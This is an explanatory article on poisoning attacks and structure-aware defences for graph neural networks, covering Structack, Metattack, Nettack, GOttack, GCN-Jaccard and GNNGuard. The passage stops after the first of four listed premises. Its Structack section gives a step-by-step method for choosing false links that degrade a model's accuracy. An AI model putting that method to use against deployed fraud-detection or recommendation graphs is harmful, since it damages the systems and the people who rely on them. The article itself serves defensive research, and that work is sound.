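# Structure-aware defences for graph neural networks against poisoning

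## Graph neural networks, poisoned links, centrality and similarity

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for linked items, such as papers that cite other papers or accounts that send each other money. The items are the nodes of a graph, and the model classifies each node using both its own data and the nodes linked to it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model class for data with relational structure, with uses including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

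Because the model relies on links, an attacker can lower its accuracy by adding false ones before training, for instance by opening fake accounts and befriending real ones, without touching any other item's own data. This is a form of poisoning, and Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) showed in *Structack* that it works even when the attacker sees only the links. A structure-aware defence uses the pattern of links to decide which links the model should rely on, and how heavily.

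### Classifying papers by their words and citations

Most research on these attacks uses citation networks. Each node is a paper and each link is a citation, with its direction ignored. Each paper's features record the words it contains. Some papers are labelled with their subject, and the task is to predict the subject of the rest.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model with only 20 labelled papers per subject. This gave 140 labels for the 2,708 papers on seven subjects in Cora (about 5%), and 60 labels for the 19,717 papers on three subjects in Pubmed (0.3%). Training also used the words and citations of all the unlabelled papers.

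Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual undefended GNN in studies of attacks. It consists of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ(D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) H W)

The parts do the following:

- H is a table with one row of numbers per node. In the first layer these are the node's features.
- A is the table of links, also called the adjacency matrix. It has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. It also has a 1 for each node paired with itself, so that a node keeps some of its own data. Multiplying A by H gives each node the sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows.
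- D holds each node's degree, meaning its number of links, with the self-link included. The two factors D^(-1/2) multiply the link between nodes i and j by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two degrees. Without this step, nodes with very many links would end up with very large numbers.
- W is a table of weights, the part that training adjusts. It determines how strongly each feature counts.
- σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

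Kipf and Welling used two layers, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two links away. The last layer turns each paper's row into probabilities for the possible subjects. Training adjusts the weights to make the known subjects of the labelled papers more probable.

A graph of seven papers shows how a false link affects a layer. Suppose the citations are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 5–7 and 6–7. With self-links included, paper 1 has degree 3, and papers 2 and 3 have degree 4. Paper 1's sum therefore gives its own row a weight of 1/3 and the rows of papers 2 and 3 a weight of 1/√12, about 0.29, each. An attacker then links papers 1 and 7, which are at opposite ends of the graph. Both now have degree 4, and all four weights in paper 1's sum become 1/4. The previously unlinked paper 7 now has the same weight in that sum as each of paper 1's real neighbours.

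Neighbours' rows are useful because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label and have similar features. If papers 1 to 4 are about genetics and papers 5 to 7 about statistics, eight of the nine links join papers on the same subject, so averaging over neighbours mostly combines the features of papers on the same subject. Using the links can make classification much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that ignored the links classified 56% of nodes correctly, while a two-layer GCN classified 80% correctly.

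### Poisoning, evasion and the budget

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters the graph after training, without changing the model's weights. In poisoning, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it.

Poisoning and evasion are easy to tell apart for image classifiers, because the training pictures and the pictures to classify are separate sets. A citation network is a single graph, and its unlabelled papers already take part in training through their words and links, which is known as transductive learning. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, concluded that evasion with fixed weights is unrealistic in this setting, because anyone who alters the graph to be classified has also altered the training data. Their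 argument applies to a model that trains from scratch on each version of the graph. If the operator keeps the old weights while new links come in, the threat is evasion instead.

Poisoning is harder to plan, because the attacker has to choose changes that will do harm after the model has adapted to them. This means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Poisoning can also do far more damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) tested an attack now known as Metattack by altering a quarter of the links in Cora-ML, another citation network. Almost all the harm came from what the model learned from the altered graph. Weights trained on the clean graph classified 85% of nodes correctly on that graph and 83% on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph classified only 52% correctly, even on the clean graph.

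That attack is meant to lower overall accuracy, which makes it an untargeted, or global, attack. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, either directly, through that node's own links and features, or indirectly, through other nodes. Poisoning has a smaller advantage in targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested Nettack, a targeted attack, with a single change per target. Averaged over three graphs and four undefended models, it caused errors on 27.76% of targets when the model was not retrained and 32.48% when it was. The model had classified all the selected targets correctly before the attack, so these percentages are not comparable with a fall in accuracy over a whole graph.

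Every attack has a budget, the number of links the attacker may add or remove. If A′ is the table of links after the attack, the condition is

Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ, summed once over each pair of nodes u and v,

where Δ is the budget. Hussain and colleagues set it as a share of all links, usually 5%, rounded down. For their version of Cora, which has 5,069 links, that allows 253 changes. Moving a link from one place to another costs two, one for the removal and one for the insertion, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, count it that way in their proofs. Some studies add a further condition. Zügner and colleagues reject any change that would noticeably shift the distribution of degrees, on the grounds that a defender could spot such a shift with a simple count.

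An attacker could also alter features, but altering links has proved more effective. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) concentrates on links for this reason. Zügner and Günnemann tested attacks with a 10% budget on the citation network Citeseer. Changing only links raised the GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 38.6%, while changing both links and word features raised it to 37.2%. They suspected that the comparison was unfair to the mixed attack, since one altered word counted as much against the budget as one altered link and probably did less harm.

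### Centrality and similarity

The links alone are enough to calculate measures of centrality, which show how prominent a node is, and measures of structural similarity, which show how close two nodes are. The seven-paper graph, without the false link, is small enough to work them out by hand.

Degree is the simplest measure of centrality. Papers 2, 3, 4 and 5 have degree 3, and papers 1, 6 and 7 have degree 2, not counting self-links.

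A node's PageRank is the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker follows randomly chosen links and occasionally jumps to a random node. In a connected, undirected graph, a walker who never jumped would spend time at each node in exact proportion to its degree, so PageRank and degree tend to rank nodes similarly.

Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node, and it can differ sharply between nodes of equal degree. Papers 2 and 4 both have degree 3. Every route from papers 1, 2 and 3 to papers 5, 6 and 7 passes through paper 4, so its betweenness is 9. Paper 2 lies only on the shortest routes from paper 1 to papers 4, 5, 6 and 7, and there is always an equally short route through paper 3. Each of those four pairs therefore counts as a half, which gives paper 2 a betweenness of 2.

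The basic measures for a pair of nodes are distance, which is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the number of neighbours they share.

| Pair of papers | Linked | Distance | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | yes | 1 | 2 (papers 1 and 4) |
| 1 and 4 | no | 2 | 2 (papers 2 and 3) |
| 6 and 7 | yes | 1 | 1 (paper 5) |
| 4 and 5 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | no | 4 | 0 |

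The link between papers 4 and 5 is genuine, but they have no neighbour in common because it is the only bridge between the two halves of the graph. It therefore looks the same as the false link between papers 1 and 7 if we compare only shared neighbours.

Katz similarity also counts longer routes, by adding up all the walks between two nodes, including walks that revisit a node, and giving less weight to longer ones. The formula is the sum of (αA)ⁱ over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where A is the table of links without self-links. α must be below the inverse of A's largest eigenvalue, or the sum grows without limit. Papers 1 and 4 have two walks of length 2 between them, so with α = 1/4 these walks contribute 2 × (1/4)², or 0.125, to their similarity. The two shortest walks between papers 1 and 7 have length 4 and contribute only 0.008.

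A community is a group of nodes with many links inside it and few to the rest of the graph. Papers 1 to 4 form one, with five of their six possible links present, and papers 5 to 7 form another, with all three possible links present. Only one of the twelve possible links between the groups exists. Hussain and colleagues find the communities with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm, and score the similarity of two nodes by the density of links between their communities.

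Feature similarity compares papers' words, which none of these measures do, and it can disagree with them. Suppose paper 2 reports an experiment on yeast and paper 3 sets out the statistical test behind it. They cite each other and share two neighbours, so structurally they are as close as any pair in the graph, but they may have few words in common. A defence that compares words could wrongly flag the link between them as false, while one that counts shared neighbours would keep it.

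### The yardstick attacks and the benchmark graphs

Five attacks serve as yardsticks in much of this research:

- Random insertion adds links between pairs of nodes picked by chance.
- DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", removes links between nodes with the same label and adds links between nodes with different labels.
- Nettack, the targeted attack of Zügner and colleagues, makes one change at a time, each time picking the one that most favours a wrong label for the target in a simplified GCN.
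- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, treats the table of links as a setting of the training process and calculates which change would most increase the model's error after training.
- PGD (projected gradient descent), from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, first allows fractional changes to links, improves them step by step within the budget, and then draws whole changes at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

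The attacks assume very different amounts of knowledge. Random insertion needs none. Nettack and Metattack need the features and some of the labels, which they use to train a stand-in for the real model, and PGD needs the real model's weights. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) proposed DICE as a way for a group to hide from community-detection software by "unfriending" some members and befriending outsiders. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for that purpose. Attack studies apply DICE with labels in place of communities.

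DICE in effect targets homophily directly, and its results show that lower homophily explains only part of the damage from poisoning. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests on Cora-ML with a 5% budget, DICE used every true label and raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack used only a tenth of the labels and raised it to 24.5%. Most of Metattack's changes also reduced homophily, with 71% adding links between different classes and another 15% removing links within a class. Some of those changes evidently do much more harm than others, but Zügner and Günnemann could not say what distinguished them.

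Four of the five usual benchmark graphs are citation networks. The fifth, Polblogs, consists of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election, each labelled with one of two political leanings. The sizes below come from Hussain and colleagues, and the average degree and 5% budget are calculated from these sizes.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Features | Labels | Average degree | 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
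| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.5 | 183 |
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.1 | 253 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.7 | 399 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 1,490 | 2 | 27.4 | 835 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 2,216 |

Dataset sizes vary between studies. Kipf and Welling used all of Cora (2,708 papers and 5,429 links) and Citeseer (3,327 papers and 4,732 links). Attack studies commonly keep only the largest connected part of a graph, in which a path joins every pair of nodes. Even then, link counts can differ. Zügner and colleagues report the same 2,110 nodes for Citeseer but 3,757 links.

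Polblogs is also odd because Zügner and Günnemann list no features for it. The 1,490 in the table matches the number of blogs in the full collection, so each "feature" presumably just identifies one blog. A defence that compares features therefore has no useful information to compare.

The citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are all strongly homophilic, but undefended models are vulnerable on other graphs too. Ngo and colleagues also attacked Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked nodes often have different labels. A single change per target caused errors on 34% of targets in these two graphs, compared with 28% in the citation networks. With five changes per target, the figures were 47% and 52%, respectively.

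## How an attacker who sees only the links chooses them

Structack needs only the table of links. The attacker does not know the nodes' features or labels, or the GNN's type or weights. The attacker can only add links, up to the budget, and aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

The attacker must choose which nodes get false links and which of those nodes to join. Hussain and colleagues worked out both choices from the way a GCN combines neighbours. They concluded that the attacker should pick nodes of low centrality and join pairs of low structural similarity.

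### Why a neighbour with few links has more influence

Their derivation uses a simplified GCN without the non-linear function σ. One layer then gives node u the row

h′ᵤ = Σ hᵥ / √(dᵤdᵥ), summed over u's neighbours v and u itself,

where h stands for a node's row of numbers and d for its degree, counting the self-link. Any change in the row of a neighbour w therefore reaches u multiplied by 1/√(dᵤd_w). If u has degree 4, a neighbour of degree 2 has a weight of 1/√8, or 0.35. A neighbour of degree 50 has a weight of 1/√200, or 0.07.

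With more layers, w's data can reach u by several routes. Each step between two nodes a and b multiplies the data by 1/√(dₐd_b). A node in the middle of a route takes part in two steps, so it contributes 1/√d twice, which makes 1/d. The nodes at the two ends contribute 1/√d once each. For K layers this gives

influence of w on u = 1/√(dᵤd_w) × Σ (1/d₁ × 1/d₂ × … ),

where the sum runs over all routes of K steps, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the degrees of the nodes between the two ends. Routes can use self-links.

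A two-layer GCN has two such routes between linked nodes that share no neighbours. One uses u's self-link and contributes 1/dᵤ, and the other uses w's self-link and contributes 1/d_w. The neighbour of degree 2 then has an influence of 0.35 × (1/4 + 1/2), or 0.27, on the node of degree 4, while the neighbour of degree 50 has an influence of 0.07 × (1/4 + 1/50), or 0.02. The gap has grown from a factor of 5 to a factor of 14.

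The formula is symmetric in the degrees of the two linked nodes, so a node with few links is also easier to influence. Suppose a paper has one genuine citation link, to a paper of degree 10. Its self-link brings its own degree to 2, so the genuine neighbour has a weight of 1/√20, or 0.22. If an attacker links it to another paper that also had only one link, both papers go up to degree 3. The false neighbour then has a weight of 1/3, which is more than the genuine neighbour's weight, now reduced to 1/√30, or 0.18.

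Hussain and colleagues checked that this also holds for an ordinary GCN, with σ included. They sorted the nodes of each graph into ten equal groups by degree. For every pair of groups, they added 5% more links between randomly chosen members and trained a GCN on the resulting graph. Links between low-degree nodes did the most damage, and those between high-degree nodes the least.

### Why distant nodes tend to have different labels

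An influential false neighbour does little harm, and may even help, if its features resemble those of the genuine neighbours, because averaging it in then changes little. The attacker needs to link nodes with different labels but cannot see the labels.

An attacker can use communities to find such pairs indirectly. Nodes in the same community tend to share a label, and short paths usually connect them. Two nodes that are far apart are therefore more likely to belong to different communities and so have different labels. The seven-paper graph from the previous section has twelve unlinked pairs. Five are at distance 2, and one of these, papers 1 and 4, lies within the genetics group. The other seven are at distance 3 or 4, and all of them pair a genetics paper with a statistics paper.

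To test this, Hussain and colleagues picked random nodes and, for each one, sorted all other nodes into ten equal groups by their distance from it. They ran the experiment once per group, linking each picked node to a random member of that group. The GCN lost more accuracy when the false links joined distant nodes.

### Choosing and pairing the nodes

Structack combines the two findings. For a budget of k links, it works as follows:

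1. Calculate the centrality of every node and take the 2k nodes with the lowest values.
2. Put the k lowest of these in one group and the other k in a second group.
3. Calculate the structural similarity of every pair with one node from each group.
4. Pair off the two groups so that the total similarity is as low as possible, and add a link between the nodes in each pair. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing problems, finds the best arrangement.

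Suppose the attacker has a budget of two links on the seven-paper graph, measures centrality by degree, and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered paper. The method selects papers 1, 6, 7 and 2, in that order, and splits them into the groups {1, 6} and {7, 2}. There are two ways to pair papers across the groups. Pairing 1 with 2 and 6 with 7 would join papers that are already linked. Pairing 1 with 7 and 6 with 2 joins papers at distances 4 and 3, so the method adds those two links. Both links connect genetics to statistics.

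Hussain and colleagues tried five measures of centrality: degree, PageRank, betweenness, closeness (how short a node's paths to all others are) and eigenvector centrality (which gives more weight to links to prominent nodes). For similarity they used distance, Katz similarity and the density of links between communities. They also tried random choice at each step, making 24 combinations.

Some of these methods run quickly. Choosing by degree and pairing by community took under two minutes on Pubmed, the largest of the five graphs, while PGD took 26 hours and Metattack had not finished after three weeks.

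### How much accuracy the GCN lost

The main tests used the five benchmark graphs, a 5% budget and an undefended GCN. For each graph, Hussain and colleagues made five random splits of the nodes, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and trained the model five times on each split. Seven combinations of centrality and similarity outperformed the rest, with no significant difference among the seven. The table shows the range of their results next to the results of other attacks.

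| GCN accuracy (%) | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random links | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Structack | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 | 84.1–84.8 |
| DICE (knows labels) | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack (knows features and some labels) | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | did not finish |
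| PGD (also knows the model's weights) | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

On Cora, Structack lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 3 for random links and 6.6 for Metattack, so knowing the features and labels helped the attacker only a little. On Polblogs, the best combinations did more damage than Metattack. On Citeseer, any loss from Structack was smaller than the spread between repeated runs, while PGD lowered accuracy by 8 points. An attacker evidently needs more than the links to do real harm on that graph.

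How the attacker chooses nodes and how it pairs them have separate effects, which help explain why Polblogs fared so badly. In the next table, the attacker chooses nodes by degree and pairs them by community.

| Choice of nodes | Choice of pairs | Cora accuracy (%) | Polblogs accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Low degree | Random | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| Random | Low similarity | 80.4 | 79.9 |
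| Low degree | Low similarity | 78.5 | 75.7 |

Hussain and colleagues concluded that the choice of nodes generally matters more than the choice of pairs. That fits Cora, but on Polblogs the pairing made the larger difference. The number of labels is a likely reason. If Cora's seven labels were equally common, 86% of random pairs would already have different labels, so choosing pairs carefully could add little. With two equally common labels, as in Polblogs, half of random links would join nodes with the same label and do little harm.

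Polblogs is an easy target for two other reasons. Its nodes have no useful features, so a GCN can use only the links. The attacker's budget is also very large for the number of nodes. The 835 false links have 1,670 ends, and there are only 1,222 blogs, so some blogs must have received more than one. On the citation graphs, each selected node gets a single false link, and the attack directly affects between 17% of nodes (Citeseer) and 28% (Cora-ML).

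An attack that uses only the links is therefore most serious when the model depends heavily on links, when there are few classes, and when the attacker can add many links per node. Where the features are informative and the graph is sparse, the same 5% budget lowers accuracy by a few points at most.

The tests also let the attacker link any two nodes in the graph, which few real attackers can do. Someone with a fake account can befriend strangers but cannot make two strangers befriend each other. Hussain and colleagues acknowledged that this ability might not carry over to real attacks, but kept it because the attacks they compared with Structack have it too.

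They did not test a defended model either, although they measured how noticeable the false links were. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to a GCN that uses every link without checking it. Their derivation also relies on the GCN's usual degree weighting, and a model that weights neighbours differently might require a different attack. They ended by calling for "more structure-aware defense mechanisms".

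### Peripheral positions and the GOttack attack

Later work on targeted attacks also found that nodes on the periphery of a graph are useful to an attacker. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a node's position by the small subgraphs it belongs to. A connected subgraph of two to five nodes can take 30 possible shapes, which contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. The method counts how often each node occupies each orbit.

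Two orbits mattered most. Orbit 15 is either end of a chain of five nodes. Orbit 18 is the end of the longest arm of a fork, where a central node has three neighbours and one of those has a further neighbour. Nodes that mostly occupy these two orbits tend to be on the periphery, far from much of the graph. Linking a target to one of them is therefore likely to bring in data from a node with a different label, which is also why Structack joins distant pairs.

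GOttack uses these positions only to draw up a shortlist, which contained between 3% and 24% of the nodes in the five graphs tested. It then trains a simplified GCN and picks the shortlisted node whose link to the target, when added or removed, most favours a wrong label. This step needs features and training labels, so GOttack requires much more knowledge than Structack.

Alom and colleagues made the shortlist by examining which nodes existing attacks chose. On Cora, the peripheral group contained 24% of nodes but was involved in 77% of Nettack's first changes. On Polblogs, the figures were 9% and 97.5%. They called the strategy universal, but their results show exceptions. On Pubmed, the group's share of first changes (25%) was close to its share of nodes (20%). On BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers in which most links join nodes with different labels, both shares were around 3%.

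The attack was somewhat stronger than its rivals in the original tests. With one change per target, its median error rate over 15 combinations of graph and undefended model was 52%, compared with 47% for Nettack. Alom and colleagues also tested four defended models:

- RobustGCN represents each node by a range of values and gives less weight to uncertain neighbours.
- GCN-Jaccard removes links between nodes whose features have little in common.
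- MedianGCN takes a median of the neighbours' values in place of a weighted sum.
- GCN-SVD replaces the table of links with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest patterns.

| Targets misclassified after one change by GOttack (%) | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 41.5 | 46.1 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| RobustGCN | 43.0 | 48.1 | 40.0 | 35.1 |
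| GCN-Jaccard | 39.0 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 20.0 |
| MedianGCN | 32.1 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 19.0 |
| GCN-SVD | 28.1 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

GCN-SVD and MedianGCN, which do not compare features, reduced errors on all four graphs. GCN-Jaccard helped slightly on the citation networks but did worse than no defence on Polblogs, which has no informative features to compare. Even the best defence left a quarter of the targets misclassified on Cora and Citeseer. The attack may not have caused all of those errors, because the targets were nodes that an undefended GCN had classified correctly, and a defended model could have misclassified some of them before the attack.

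These figures also depend on how researchers select targets. Alom and colleagues followed common practice and used the ten targets the model was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about, and twenty random ones. Ngo and colleagues, whose team included everyone behind GOttack, later repeated the tests with 50 targets, including the ten with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. They also tuned each model before attacking it.

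GOttack's advantage over Nettack largely disappeared. One change by GOttack caused a GCN to misclassify 33% of targets on Cora, 34% on Citeseer and 36% on Pubmed, compared with 33%, 36% and 34% for Nettack.

Degree made a much bigger difference than the choice between these two attacks. In the same study, poisoning caused undefended models to make errors on only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, but low-degree targets remained vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues suggested that defences should prioritise low-degree nodes instead of protecting every node equally. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) presents a defence along these lines, which starts by identifying low-degree nodes and low-similarity nodes as the two groups that attacks usually exploit.

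### Why attacks on features favour high-degree nodes

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) found that the best attack makes its largest changes at nodes of high degree, which seems to contradict all this. But the attacker in that paper has full knowledge of the model's weights and alters features, not links.

They looked for the change in features that would most alter the output of a simplified GCN without σ. The budget limits the sum of the squares of all the changes. If γ is this limit, the best change to the feature table is

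ΔX = √γ · v wᵀ.

Here v and w are unit vectors, v with one entry per node and w with one entry per feature. The entry of v for node i is proportional to √dᵢ, and w is the combination of features to which the model's weights respond most strongly. They called this a separation principle because v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights.

The square root follows from the formula for a single layer. If each node u starts with the value √dᵤ, where dᵤ counts its neighbours and itself, it receives √dᵥ/√(dᵤdᵥ), or 1/√dᵤ, from each node v in that count. These dᵤ contributions add up to √dᵤ, the value u started with. This pattern therefore passes through any number of layers without shrinking, whereas every other pattern shrinks in a connected graph. An attacker with a limited budget does best to put all of it into this pattern.

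A node of degree 50 therefore gets five times as much change as a node of degree 2. In the derivation behind Structack, the neighbour of degree 50 had a fifth of the weight of the neighbour of degree 2. Both results come from the factor 1/√(dᵤd_w), and they differ because the attackers' budgets limit different things.

Each link an attacker adds counts against the attacker's limit on changes and gives only the influence that passes through that link. Altering a node's features also counts against the limit, but the alteration spreads through all the links the node already has. Suppose two nodes have degrees 50 and 2, counting each node's link to itself, and all their other neighbours have degree 4. The first node has 49 other neighbours and a weight of 0.07 with each, or about 3.5 in total. The second has one other neighbour, with a weight of 0.35. The high-degree node has less influence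 on any one neighbour but ten times as much on all of them together.

When the attacker wants to change the prediction for one node, Mafi and colleagues showed that the best attack divides the change among the nodes it controls in proportion to their influence on the target, the same influence that Hussain and colleagues calculated. If two neighbours of the target share no other neighbours with it, the one with the lower degree gets the larger change. High-degree nodes get the larger changes only when the attacker is trying to disturb the whole graph.

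Degree also accounts for less of the damage from feature attacks than the formula might suggest. Most of the damage comes from pushing all the nodes in the same direction. On Cora-ML, the full attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%. When Mafi and colleagues kept w but replaced v with random numbers, accuracy fell only to 74.3%. But random numbers are both positive and negative, so changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel out. A fairer comparison used the same budget to change every node equally in the same direction. Across the graphs tested, that attack came within 3 to 10 percentage points of the full one.

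An earlier attack on features also concentrated on prominent nodes. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) scores each node by how often short random walks from all the other nodes end there, which is close to PageRank. The attacker changes the features of the highest-scoring nodes, except those above a set degree, because hubs are hard to take control of. Hussain and colleagues presented their preference for low-degree nodes as the opposite of this approach, but here too their attacker was adding links while the other was changing features.

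Mafi and colleagues left open whether a similar formula exists for the best set of false links. Links are harder to analyse this way because each new one changes the degrees of two nodes, which changes the weights of all their existing links.

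## Defences that read links and defences that read features

A defence against false links can use each link's place in the graph, the features of the two nodes it joins, or both. GCN-SVD is purely structure-aware because it uses only the adjacency matrix, while GCN-Jaccard compares only node features. Pro-GNN uses both to learn a cleaned adjacency matrix while it trains the model.

A defence counts as using structure if rewiring the rest of the graph could change its decision about a given link, and as using features if rewriting the two nodes' features could change that decision. Reading the list of links is not enough to make a defence structure-aware, because every defence needs that list, if only to know which pairs of nodes to check.

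### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard, which some papers call Jaccard-GCN, comes from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019). It relies on two habits of attackers, which *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) describes as generally accepted: they add links more often than they remove them, and they tend to join dissimilar nodes. The defence measures how many words two linked papers share:

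J = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that both papers contain, and M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the numbers of words found only in the first paper and only in the second. J is 0 for papers with no words in common and 1 for papers with exactly the same words. The defence calculates J for every link, deletes the links that score too low, and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. It needs only one pass through the links, so it is quick even on large graphs.

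In the original evidence, one attacked node shared at least one feature with each of its genuine neighbours, so every link with a similarity of 0 came from the attacker. Few graphs will separate genuine links from the attacker's so clearly. Suppose the linked papers on yeast and statistics in the earlier example contain 18 and 20 of the listed words, with 2 in common. Their similarity is 2/(2 + 16 + 18), or 0.056. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tried thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The two lower thresholds would keep this genuine link, and the highest would delete it.

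The formula also works only with features that are either present or absent. For features with continuous values, *GANI* (2022) substitutes cosine similarity, which measures how closely two rows of numbers point in the same direction. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, includes GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD, which clean a graph before training.

### Giving similar neighbours more weight

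Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, proposed a defence that adjusts the weight of each neighbour in every layer, where GCN-Jaccard decides once whether to delete a link. GNNGuard works with many types of GNN. In each layer it does the following for a node u:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between u's row of numbers and that of each neighbour v, which is sᵤᵥ = (hᵤ · hᵥ) / (‖hᵤ‖ ‖hᵥ‖).
2. Turn the similarities into weights. Neighbour v gets (sᵤᵥ / S) × N/(N + 1), where S is the sum of the similarities and N is the number of neighbours whose similarity is not zero. Node u itself gets 1/(N + 1).
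3. Prune suspicious links. The weight that u gives to v usually differs from the weight that v gives to u. A small learned function combines the two, and the link's weight becomes zero if the result is below a threshold.
4. Blend the new weights with those from the previous layer, in proportions that the model learns. This keeps the graph from changing abruptly between layers.

After an attacker links paper 1 to paper 7 in the seven-paper graph, an ordinary GCN updates paper 1 by giving a weight of 1/4 to each of papers 1, 2, 3 and 7. If paper 1's cosine similarity is 0.6 with paper 2, 0.5 with paper 3 and 0.1 with paper 7, GNNGuard gives those three papers weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.06 before any pruning, and paper 1 keeps 1/4. The neighbours' weights depend only on the ratios between their similarities, so if the genuine neighbours, papers 2 and 3, also had similarities of 0.1, all the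 weights would return to 1/4.

Zhang and Zitnik tested the defence with Nettack, letting the attacker make as many changes as the target had neighbours. They chose 40 targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The table gives results for a GCN on two standard citation networks, a larger citation network (ogbn-arxiv), and a protein interaction network.

| Accuracy on targets after the attack (%) | Cora | Citeseer | ogbn-arxiv | Proteins |
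|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.0 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 52.5 | 43.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| GCN-SVD | 47.5 | 61.5 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| GNNGuard | 70.5 | 72.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |

GNNGuard did best on all four graphs. GCN-SVD, which ignores features, beat GCN-Jaccard on three of them, so the links alone contained useful evidence of this attack.

GNNGuard helped more against Metattack on Cora when the attacker altered 25% of the links than when it altered 5%, the budget in the main Structack tests. The defence raised accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9% at the 25% budget, but only from 77.1% to 77.6% at 5%.

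GNNGuard is harder to classify than GCN-Jaccard. Its weights depend on a node's other neighbours, and after the first layer each node's representation already includes data from its neighbours. Rewiring the graph could therefore change a link's weight, so the defence uses both links and features. But it gives a link a low weight when the two nodes' representations differ, and those representations start out as features. If the features are useless or false, GNNGuard has little other information for weighting links.

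### Structural roles and graphs without features

Zhang and Zitnik also made a version of GNNGuard for graphs where linked nodes may have different features but similar structural roles. It replaces each node's row with 73 counts of how often the node occupies each position, or orbit, in small subgraphs. GOttack uses the same orbits. The rest of the method is unchanged, but this version is structure-aware because the counts come only from links.

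The GNNGuard paper tests a structural version of the defence on artificial graphs, each a ring with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached. The graphs had 1,000 nodes, 3,200 links and no features, so GCN-Jaccard could not run. Nettack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%. The structural version of GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%, compared with 59.5% for GCN-SVD. The test suits the defence unusually well because each node's label was its structural role. On a real graph, a node's role may reveal little about its label.

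Nodes with similar roles can also be far apart. The Structack attack joins distant nodes of low centrality, many of which have similar roles. After the false link between papers 1 and 7 is added, for example, each paper has three links and belongs to one triangle. If we count only their positions in subgraphs of two or three nodes, the cosine similarity of their counts is 0.99. A defence that relies on links between nodes with similar roles would rely on this false link.

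Polblogs raises a different problem because no two blogs there appear to share any features. Every link would then have a Jaccard similarity of 0, and any threshold above 0 would delete every link. That may be why GCN-Jaccard's error rate on Polblogs in the GOttack tests was about the same as guessing between two labels. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) also notes that GCN-Jaccard works only when node features are available.

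One way round this is to use each node's row in the table of links as its features. The Jaccard formula, again unchanged, then divides the number of neighbours two nodes share by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. This makes the defence structure-aware.

### Four premises behind structure-aware defence

The case for using structure against an attack like Structack depends on four premises:

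1. Links chosen for low centrality and low similarity leave a mark in the structure of the graph.
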